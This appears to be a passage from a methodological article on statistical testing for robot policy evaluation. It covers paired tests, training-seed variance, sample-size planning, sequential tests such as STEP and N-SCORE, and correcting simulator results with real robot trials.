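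The paper's conclusion that such differences are likely to be random fluctuations goes too far, because the interval includes a gain of up to 5 points, which many VLA papers would present as a major result. The study also reports each model's best score among 15 checkpoints, which favours a model whose scores fluctuate more, and the test does not correct for this.

Chen and colleagues found almost the same gain with far more episodes. These are their results for the full version of the new model:

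| | π0.5 succeeds | π0.5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New model succeeds** | 7,986 | 661 |
| **New model fails** | 484 | 899 |

The new model won 661 of the 1,145 discordant episodes and lost 484. This is a net gain of 177 successes in 10,030 episodes, or 1.8 percentage points, with a published interval of 1.1 to 2.4 and p = 0.0000002. With the same success rates and share of discordant pairs but only 540 episodes, the split would have been about 36 to 26 and p about 0.25 (own calculation). The two studies therefore differ mainly in the number of episodes, and it would be wrong to conclude from the p-values that one method works and the other doesn't.

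Pairing also reduced the number of episodes needed for the same precision by a factor of 2.2. If the outcomes of the two checkpoints had been unrelated, about 2,500 episodes would have been discordant instead of 1,145 (own calculations).

Pairing also works on a real robot, though less exactly. The study of geometric models used a grid on the table to position objects for a humanoid robot, and repeated the same 90 placements for each model. A version of GR00T that feeds 3D information into the language model succeeded in 25 placements, and ordinary GR00T succeeded in 20 (p = 0.511). The difference was clearer in reaching and touching the object, which the 3D version did 76 times and ordinary GR00T 52 times (p < 0.001). The 3D version seems to have lost most of that advantage in later stages of the task.

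### What extra training seeds add

The p-value of 0.0000002 applies to two particular checkpoints. Chen and colleagues trained their model with other seeds to find out whether the training method reliably produces better checkpoints. They also trained a control without the connection that feeds the predicted future into the robot's actions. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus. I calculated the totals for seeds 43 and 44.

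| Checkpoint | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 90.97% | 88.28% | 79.97% | 79.00% | 84.45% |
| New model, seed 42 | 93.88% | 90.31% | 80.93% | 80.23% | 86.21% |
| New model, seed 43 | 92.80% | 90.51% | 81.51% | 83.76% | 87.04% |
| New model, seed 44 | 92.13% | 89.56% | 81.09% | 83.25% | 86.40% |
| New model, seed 45 | not reported | 90.31% | 80.97% | 83.01% | not reported |
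| Control without the connection, one seed | 92.21% | 90.39% | 81.63% | 83.17% | 86.75% |

Every new checkpoint beat the original on every suite. For the three seeds with complete results, the average gain is 2.1 points, with a 95% t interval of 1.0 to 3.2 (own calculation). This is good evidence that the new model would also beat this π0.5 checkpoint on these episodes if it were trained again. For the Spatial suite alone, the interval is wider, at −0.2 to 4.2 points (own calculation), because the gain varied from 1.2 to 2.9 points across the three seeds.

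The extra training data alone do not explain the gain. The original checkpoint had not been trained on LIBERO-Plus, so Chen and colleagues trained the ordinary π0.5 architecture on the same data for the same number of steps. Its score fell to 82.59%.

The extra seeds also cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the connection makes performance on long tasks worse. The seed-42 model scored 2.9 points below the control on these tasks (p = 0.0004), but the other three seeds scored between 83.0% and 83.8%, close to the control's 83.2%. Seed 42 may have produced a checkpoint that was poor at long tasks. McNemar's test correctly detected a difference between the two checkpoints, but it could not show whether the design or the seed caused it.

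Over all episodes, the control scored 0.5 points higher than the seed-42 model, with an interval of −0.1 to 1.2 points. Its score also falls between those of the new model's seeds. The new model's advantage over π0.5 is well supported, but there is no evidence that the connection improves overall success. The simplified version from the first example scored 0.6 points lower than the full model, with p = 0.06, so this difference is also uncertain.

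### Two attacks on one policy

Two attacks on the same checkpoint are easier to compare than two training methods, because the weights don't change. Researchers can run every scene without an attack, with attack A and with attack B, then apply McNemar's test to the scenes where only one attack causes a failure.

The unattacked episodes also show how many successes the attack turned into failures and how many failures it turned into successes. With only two failure rates, readers can't work out these counts unless they assume that the attack never helps the robot. If a program searched for each attack, a claim about the search methods also requires repeated searches.

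Chen and colleagues ran a test of this form, though not as an attack. They replaced the model's prediction of the future with other values and repeated the 2,402 Spatial episodes. Random values reduced successes from 2,255 to 2,170, and predictions taken from other episodes reduced them to 2,218. Both drops were significant, with p-values of 0.000000003 and 0.004. Each p-value comes from comparing one change with normal operation, so the two p-values can't establish that random values do more damage. That would take a direct paired test between the two changed versions.

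Comparing an attack's effect on two tasks adds even more uncertainty. The printed patch that Wang and colleagues tested on a real robot lowered success by 10 points more on one task than on the other, but this difference has a margin of error of about ±22 points (own calculation).

As with intervals, treating related episodes as independent can make a difference look too certain. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which studies how corrupted text affects a VLA model on LIBERO-Goal, avoids this by averaging 60 episodes per task and comparing only the ten task averages. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size from 1 to 10 and adds up the ranks of those in the expected direction. The maximum total is 55, and 45 or more counts as significant. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a total of at least 45 would occur in 43 of 1,024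 cases, or 4.2% (own calculation).

### When the pairs do not match

All paired tests assume that both policies faced the same scenes. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, shows how this assumption can fail without any error message, as it did in the LIBERO evaluation code of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library.

To save time, the code can run several simulations side by side. When an episode ends, its simulation resets and moves on to another starting scene. In Islam's experiment, four simulations started with scenes 0 to 3 and should have continued with scenes 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two of them ended their episodes after 8 steps and the other two after 40. The next scenes were 20, 5, 22 and 7.

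Islam attributes this to early endings advancing some scene counters more than others. The numbers fit this explanation well, since five episodes of 8 steps take 40 steps, and five jumps of four scenes lead from scene 0 to scene 20 and from scene 2 to scene 22 (own calculation).

A policy that finishes a task quickly can get different scenes than a slower one does, even if the episode numbers and seeds match. If both policies face the same set of scenes in a different order, the researchers lose only the benefit of pairing. If the sets differ, one policy may get easier scenes, and running more episodes won't necessarily correct the bias.

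The problem depends on how the evaluation runs. Islam found no mismatches in 160 pairs when all the simulations in a job ended their episodes at the same step. In another mode, the scenes depended on the number of simulations running at once. With one simulation, every episode used scene 0, and with two, the episodes alternated between scenes 0 and 1. Islam did not find the cause of this second problem.

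Islam tested one version of LeRobot on a few tasks, using simple programs that ended episodes at set times instead of real VLA models. The results therefore don't show that any published comparison is wrong. The paper also illustrates the statistical consequences with invented numbers. In its example, the policies' success rates differ by 15 percentage points (p = 0.109) when 40 episodes are paired correctly, and by 40 points (p = 0.00003) when they are paired incorrectly. Pairing the same results incorrectly could not change the difference in success rates, so the example only makes sense if the policies also faced different scenes.

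The remedy takes little effort. Islam recommends recording which scene the simulator actually loaded and checking that the records match before running any test. A "fingerprint" calculated from the starting state and the first camera image gives a further check.

### Comparing completion times

A success rate doesn't include how long each success took. Arkhangelskiy also used these times to compare four policies, π0.5, GR00T N1.6, ACT and SmolVLA, on a real robot arm that moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. All four policies were trained on the same 449 demonstrations. A computer chose the next policy at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. Such precautions matter because swapping the side of the camera and bin changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 points.

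For each policy and object, Arkhangelskiy plotted the share of placements completed within each possible time. Unrecoverable failures, such as an object lost outside the bins, counted as taking infinitely long. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between two policies is the largest vertical gap between their curves. Arkhangelskiy averaged this distance over the four objects. To estimate how often the average would be at least this large if the policies were the same, he pooled the episodes of both policies and repeatedly drew two random groups from the pool.

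He then drew smaller samples from the recorded episodes to see how many episodes each test needed to detect a difference in at least 80% of samples. The KS test reached 80% with 25 episodes per policy and object for GR00T against ACT, and with 30 for π0.5 against ACT. Tests of the success rate within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% for either pair with up to 30 episodes. No test reached 80% for π0.5 against GR00T.

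These sample sizes are probably too small. With all the data, about 37 episodes per policy and object, the KS test gave p = 0.12 for π0.5 against GR00T. Samples of 30 gave p below 0.05 in 63% of cases, although a smaller sample should detect a difference less often. Arkhangelskiy drew the samples with replacement, so each one contained the chance differences in the original data plus new ones. This extra noise can raise or lower a difference in success rates, but it tends to widen the largest gap between two curves. By a rough estimate, even two identical policies would appear different in more than half of such samples (own calculation).

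The evidence that ACT differs from the other two is stronger. On the full data, the logrank test, a standard way to compare times until an event, gave p = 0.001 for ACT against GR00T and p = 0.004 for ACT against π0.5 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The KS test does not show which policy is better. ACT averaged 101 seconds per placement, with each placement capped at 240 seconds, while π0.5 and GR00T averaged about 77. But ACT had the highest estimated chance of beating a human operator's time, 13% against about 10% for the other two. It was more often very fast and also more often very slow. The direction of the largest gap between two policies' curves can't reliably rank them either, since Arkhangelskiy constructs three curves for which it would rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

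A significant KS result also doesn't mean that success rates differ, because two policies that always succeed can work at different speeds. It doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter, either. And because Arkhangelskiy compared trained policies without repeating their training, the result doesn't show that one type of model is generally better than another.

### Many comparisons at once

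Comparing every pair of four policies takes six tests. If all four were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26% (own calculation). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. It keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Arkhangelskiy applied it to his six logrank tests, which raised the p-value for π0.5 against ACT from 0.0007 to 0.004.

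The Toyota Research Institute team used the same correction in its study of large behavior models. According to Arkhangelskiy, the team ran the policies side by side in the same sessions, without the evaluators knowing which policy was running. It compared success counts with Barnard's exact test and scores for partial completion with Welch's t-test. It then grouped the policies by which differences were still significant after the Bonferroni correction. Two policies in the same group may still differ, since the test may have included too few runs to detect the difference.

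The correction would change how readers see the kitchen results in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*. That paper compares three modified versions of GR00T with the ordinary one on eight RoboCasa tasks, which makes 24 tests. About one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance, and three did. Two of the three favour the modified versions, but the correction raises their p-values from 0.019 and 0.007 to 0.46 and 0.17. The only result that remains significant is that Spatial Forcing made GR00T worse at moving an object from the counter to the sink, with a success rate of 76.0% instead of 93.3% (own calculations). Each task had only five kitchen scenes with 15 trials in each, so even this result may not hold in other kitchens. The paper's main conclusion, that none of the three versions changed overall success significantly, doesn't depend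 on the results for individual tasks.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main test before they see the results. This also prevents them from trying several tests and publishing the most favourable one. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* follows this approach and reports another comparison only as an effect with an interval.

On LIBERO, where many models score above 95%, the differences between leading models are often too small for these tests to confirm. In their robot learning survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) cite an audit that lists statistical insignificance among the benchmark's problems, but they do not report how many claimed gains were significant. The audit also found that a model with 90 million parameters and no language encoder came close to the best published results. A significant gain on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that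 a robot understands instructions better.

In the LIBERO results of He and colleagues, the interval for their system's gain over the original model excluded zero, which showed that the whole system helped. But its failure rate was only 0.28 points lower than that of a control version labelled "Random + gate", and the interval for that reduction ran from −0.10 to 0.67. Even 6,000 episodes per system were too few to show that the system was better than this control.

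## How many runs and episodes are needed

The number of episodes a test needs depends mainly on the size of the effect, and researchers can estimate it before they start.

### Measuring one success rate

The normal interval for a success rate p has a half-width w of 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for the number of independent episodes n gives:

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²**

Since p is unknown before the test, the cautious choice is 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. A margin of ±10 points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 episodes, and ±5 points requires 384. Abuelsamen does the same calculation with the Wilson interval and gets 93 and 381.

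Many tests are far smaller. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran five models on their simulated benchmark of 120 household tasks, with ten episodes per task for each model. They calculate a margin of about ±30 percentage points for a single task at a 50% success rate, so they treat single-task results as rough indications. Each model's average over all 1,200 episodes is much more precise. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, with a margin of about ±2.5 points if the episodes are independent (own calculation).

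Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks or about differences of less than 10 points between policies. With 100 episodes, the result for one policy on one task has an uncertainty of about ±10 points. That many episodes per task is more than enough to compare two policies' averages over all 120 tasks, but not enough to detect a 10-point difference on a single task.

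### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies takes more episodes than measuring one because both success rates are uncertain. Researchers usually plan for a 5% significance level, meaning the test wrongly finds a difference between equally good policies 5% of the time, and for 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time.

Suppose the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with a difference d and an average p̄, and each policy gets n separate episodes. If the policies were equally good, the measured difference would have a standard error of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n), and the test calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 of these. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie above this threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, this time calculated from p₁ and p₂. Solving for n gives:

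**n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / d²**

For 60% against 70%, the two terms in the bracket are 1.322 and 0.565. Their sum squared is 3.56, and dividing by 0.1² gives 356 episodes per policy. The other rows follow in the same way (own calculations):

| True success rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |
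| 97% and 98% | about 3,800 |
| 97.5% and 98% | about 13,800 |

The last two rows matter for LIBERO, where leading models score in the high nineties. In a standard run of 2,000 episodes, a 97% policy fails about 60 times and a 98% policy about 40 times. With one run of each policy, the test would detect this difference only about 53% of the time (own calculation).

Pairing the scenes helps. For paired tests, the number of scenes depends on the share q of scenes in which only one of the two policies succeeds. Abuelsamen gives the formula:

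**number of pairs = (1.96 √q + 0.84 √(q − d²))² / d²**

If the outcomes of the 97% and 98% policies were unrelated, the policies would disagree on 4.9% of scenes (q), and pairing would not reduce the number of episodes needed. If they disagreed half as often, about 1,900 scenes would be enough to detect the one-point difference (own calculation), so one pass through LIBERO could just about do it. Smaller differences need more scenes than the official list contains. Confirming the 0.28-point difference that He and colleagues could not confirm would have taken roughly 23,000 episodes per system, on nearly four times as many scenes (own calculation).

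A harder benchmark can often separate models with fewer episodes. On the *RoboLab* tasks, π0.5 scored 28.0% and the next-best model 15.5%. About 170 independent episodes per model would be enough to detect a difference that large (own calculation). Yang and colleagues also object to LIBERO because its training and test environments are nearly identical, a problem that running more episodes cannot fix.

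### Dividing the budget

More episodes also can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. *ThinkWorld* (2026) used a single training seed and states that its intervals describe variation in testing, not variation between separately trained checkpoints.

*DynamicManip* (2026) tests each setting in 100 simulated episodes and gives Wilson intervals for the success rate. On an object-catching task, the interval was 44% to 63% after training on 10 demonstrations, but 28% to 47% after 50. These intervals correspond to 54 and 37 successes, and chance differences between test episodes would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time (own calculations). It is impossible to tell from the intervals whether the extra demonstrations did harm or a training run happened to go badly.

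To plan for both kinds of variation, suppose researchers train k models, test all of them on the same m scenes, and run r episodes per scene with each model. Let S be the SD of the true success rates between trained models, and V the variance of the success probability between scenes. If a hard scene is equally hard for every model, the variance of the overall mean is approximately:

**S²/k + V/m + (p(1 − p) − V)/(kmr)**

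Training more models shrinks the first and third terms, adding scenes shrinks the second and third, and repeating each scene more times shrinks only the third. For a fixed number of episodes, a new scene is therefore at least as useful as a repeat, unless it takes much longer to set up. If the GR00T checkpoint had run its 500 episodes in 500 different kitchens instead of five, the standard error for kitchens in general would have been about 2.2 points instead of 21 (own calculation).

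If every episode has its own scene, the formula simplifies to S²/k plus p(1 − p) divided by the total number of episodes. The table applies this to a training method with a success rate of 80% and a training-seed SD of 3 points (own calculations):

| Trained models | Episodes per model | Standard error from training | Standard error from episodes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 3.0 points | 0.6 points | 3.1 points |
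| 5 | 500 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 100 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 250 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

Testing five models for 500 episodes each gives half the standard error of testing one model for 5,000, with half as many episodes in total. Even testing the five models for 100 episodes each gives a smaller standard error than testing the single model. An interval calculated from the single model's 5,000 episodes would also understate the uncertainty about the training method, at about ±1.1 points instead of about ±6.

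If training one model takes as much time or money as running c episodes, the most efficient number of episodes per model is √(c × p(1 − p))/S. In this example, that is about 420 episodes for c = 1,000 and about 1,300 for c = 10,000 (own calculations). However, researchers have to guess S from earlier work or a pilot study, and an estimate from three runs can easily be several times too small.

### Protocols in use

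According to Abuelsamen, the Toyota Research Institute team did not derive its 50 real and 200 simulated episodes per condition from a calculation. In the papers on multi-fingered hands that state a count per task or condition, the most common number of real trials is ten. The table shows what these numbers can achieve at success rates near 50%, with separate episodes for each policy (own calculations):

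| Episodes per policy | Where it occurs | Margin for one policy | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | *RoboLab*, per task; most common count for robot hands | ±31 points | 59 points |
| 50 | Toyota team, real robot | ±14 points | 28 points |
| 100 | Minimum proposed by Abuelsamen for real robots | ±10 points | 20 points |
| 200 | Toyota team and Abuelsamen, simulation | ±7 points | 14 points |
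| 500 | One LIBERO suite | ±4 points | 9 points |

To estimate a single success rate, Abuelsamen proposes at least 100 real and 200 simulated episodes per policy, task and condition. If the goal is only to compare two policies, 57 matched pairs are meant to be enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming the policies disagree in 30% of scenes. If they disagree in 50%, the number rises to 96. The 30% figure may be too low for real robots. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a third of the ball placements had a different outcome when the operator tested the same checkpoint again.

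Under the proposal, claims about new objects need 20 objects with five trials each as a first check, and 93 objects for a margin of about ±10 points.

Nobody has yet run the whole protocol. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 real episodes, or about 16 hours at one minute per episode, not counting repairs and scoring. That seems practical for a main result but not for every variant in a paper. The protocol doesn't set a number of training seeds for the success rate. It specifies three seeds only for measuring the cost of training, with the result to be reported as a range rather than a confidence interval.

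Three training seeds are common in the VLA papers from 2026, including *SOAR*, *ZERITH V2.5* and *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*. With three runs per method, an ordinary t-test has 80% power only if the methods differ by at least about 3.1 SDs. The required difference falls to about 2.0 SDs with five runs per method and 1.3 with ten. The method in *SOAR* leads its strongest baseline by about two SDs, so a repeat of that comparison would need about five seeds per method for 80% power (own calculations).

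Ten runs, as in the *RedVLA* safety tests, are clearly better than three. In those tests, ten runs were just about enough to detect the 5.5-point gap between VLA-Adapter and π0.5, which is 1.3 times the typical SD of the two models (own calculation). But ten runs of the same models on the same scenes can't replace new training runs or new scenes.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All these calculations assume that researchers fix the number of episodes in advance. Adding episodes until a difference is significant, which is tempting in practice, makes false positives more likely. If researchers test after every 20 episodes per policy and the policies are equally good, each test alone has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance that at least one test is significant is about 14% with up to five tests and about 19% with up to ten (own calculations). With no limit on the number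 of tests, they will eventually find a significant difference between two identical policies.

The results of the separate tests do not average out, because the researcher stops at the first lucky streak, before more data can offset it. The difference measured at that point therefore tends to be too large.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed the problem in simulated data. When they applied Barnard's test, which assumes a fixed number of episodes, repeatedly as results came in, its false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%. Sequential tests avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each step, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%.

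### STEP

The test that Snyder and colleagues propose is called STEP. The researcher chooses the significance level and the largest number of episodes per policy, and a computer works out the stopping rule before the first episode:

1. It divides the permitted false positive risk evenly over the possible steps. With a 5% level and at most 50 episodes per policy, each step adds 0.1 percentage points.
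2. For each step, it considers every combination of successes the two policies could have reached, and calculates how likely each one would be if the policies were equally good. It does this for many shared success rates, because the true one is unknown.
3. It marks as many combinations as possible as stopping points without exceeding the risk allowed so far.

The researcher then runs one episode with each policy, looks up the two counts, and stops or continues. If the researcher reaches the limit without a decision, the test is inconclusive.

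Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded results from real robots. The limits were 50, 200 and 500 episodes per policy for the first two comparisons and 100 for the others:

| Comparison | Measured success rates | Episodes per policy until a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoint | 56% and 92% | 19, 21 and 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, new and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8, 9 and 13 |
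| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | no decision after 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | no decision after 100 |

With STEP, the towel test could have stopped after fewer than half of its 50 episodes per policy. A test with a fixed number of episodes, planned for the same difference between the policies, would also have needed only about 23 per policy (own calculation). STEP's main advantage is that researchers don't have to know the difference in advance. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 episodes delayed its decision by only four episodes.

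STEP still needs many episodes to detect small differences. For the two carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would require a limit of about 500 episodes per policy. The fixed-sample formula gives about 450 and 490 (own calculations).

On three simulated tasks, the sequential test STEP needed 36 episodes per policy to detect a difference of 30 percentage points, 131 for 16 points, and 225 to distinguish 0% from 3%. The total of 392 was 32% lower than for one competing sequential test and 29% lower than for another, though one of them needed slightly fewer episodes for the 16-point difference.

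Early stopping also makes the order of the starting conditions important. The towel test ran each of five starting conditions ten times. If researchers ran all ten episodes of one condition before moving to the next, a test that stopped after 19 episodes would have covered only two conditions. Researchers should therefore randomize the order of the conditions from the start.

### N-SCORE and partial credit

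STEP works only with success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair of episodes, multiplies the stake by:

**1 + b × (score of the new policy − score of the old policy)**

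The evaluator must choose the bet size b, between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, the stake cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test stops and declares the new policy better when the stake reaches 20, so its false positive rate is at most 5%.

For example, if b is 0.5, the stake grows by a factor of 1.5 each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such pairs in a row are enough. If the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 in every pair, the factor is only 1.2, so the test takes 17 pairs (own calculations). In practice, N-SCORE adjusts b as the results come in.

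Ville's inequality limits how often the test declares a new policy better when it isn't. One formula in the paper wrongly states this guarantee as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better.

Snyder and colleagues tried the tests on the Toyota team's recorded episodes, comparing a pretrained and then fine-tuned policy with policies trained from scratch for single tasks. There were five simulated tasks with 200 episodes per policy and five real tasks with 50. The totals below include both policies and count the full number of episodes for a task without a decision:

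| Test | Simulated episodes, of 2,000 | Real episodes, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older betting method, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

N-SCORE with partial credit used 70% fewer simulated episodes and 43% fewer real ones than the fixed design. Most of the gain over STEP comes from partial credit rather than the new test. With success and failure alone, N-SCORE was slower than STEP, and with partial credit, the older WSR method did about as well as N-SCORE. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on a crowd-sourced real-robot benchmark, where comparing four policies by continuous scores took 1,419 episodes with N-SCORE and 1,881 with WSR.

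Partial credit also measures something different from success rate, since the policy that gets further on average isn't always the one that finishes more often. On the moderately difficult *RoboLab* tasks, a model based on PaliGemma succeeded slightly more often than π0 (4.9% against 3.6%) but had a lower average score (0.16 against 0.18). Both differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that the two measures can rank policies differently. Researchers making a claim about completed tasks still need enough episodes to compare success rates.

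The usual confidence intervals aren't valid after early stopping, even with a sequential test. In that case, Abuelsamen recommends reporting a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that holds at every step at once.

### Adding simulated episodes to real ones

Simulated episodes are easy to run, but they can badly mispredict a real robot's success rate. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated episodes and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Pooling the two sets would give a success rate of 53%, far from both the 12% in simulation and the 94% on the real robot.

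Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real episodes to correct the simulator. Their method, SureSim, recreates each real test in simulation and then adds many more simulated tests. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

**average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests + average of the additional simulated tests**

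In an invented example, a policy scores 55% in the real tests, 65% in their simulated copies, and 70% in the additional simulations. The policy scored 10 points higher in the copies than in the real tests, so we subtract 10 points from 70% to get an estimate of 60%. More of these additional simulations would make the 70% average more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the 10-point correction.

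According to Badithela and colleagues, the method therefore helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results themselves. If real and simulated scores have the same spread, their correlation has to be above 0.5 (own calculation). In three experiments with 60 paired tests each, the saving depended strongly on the correlation:

| Policy and test | Correlation | Real tests saved |
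|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, various objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, various objects in four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

For Diffusion Policy, adding 700 simulated tests narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16.0 points. Each of the 60 real tests in that experiment covered one object attempted from five positions, so they took 300 real attempts. The researchers also had to build 3D models of the objects, align the cameras and tune the lighting. This effort makes sense if they will test many policies in the same setup, but it is hard to justify for one comparison.

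They also need enough pairs to know whether the simulator is good enough. Abuelsamen calculates that with 100 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.79. A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still fail this test. The *RoboLab* benchmark put four models in the same order as a real-robot benchmark, but this would happen by chance one time in 24 (own calculation), and it doesn't show whether individual episodes match.

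A second paper called *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), on fine-grained manipulation, uses the same kind of correction and allots about 90% of the permitted error to that correction because real episodes are scarce. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) instead treats the use of a simulator as a betting problem.

Choosing real episodes more carefully can also reduce the number needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) has a budget of 100 real trials and uses the results so far to choose the next camera viewpoint, table height and object position. This can take fewer trials than random testing to reveal where a policy fails. But the chosen conditions aren't a random sample, so the success rate on them isn't an estimate of the policy's overall success rate.
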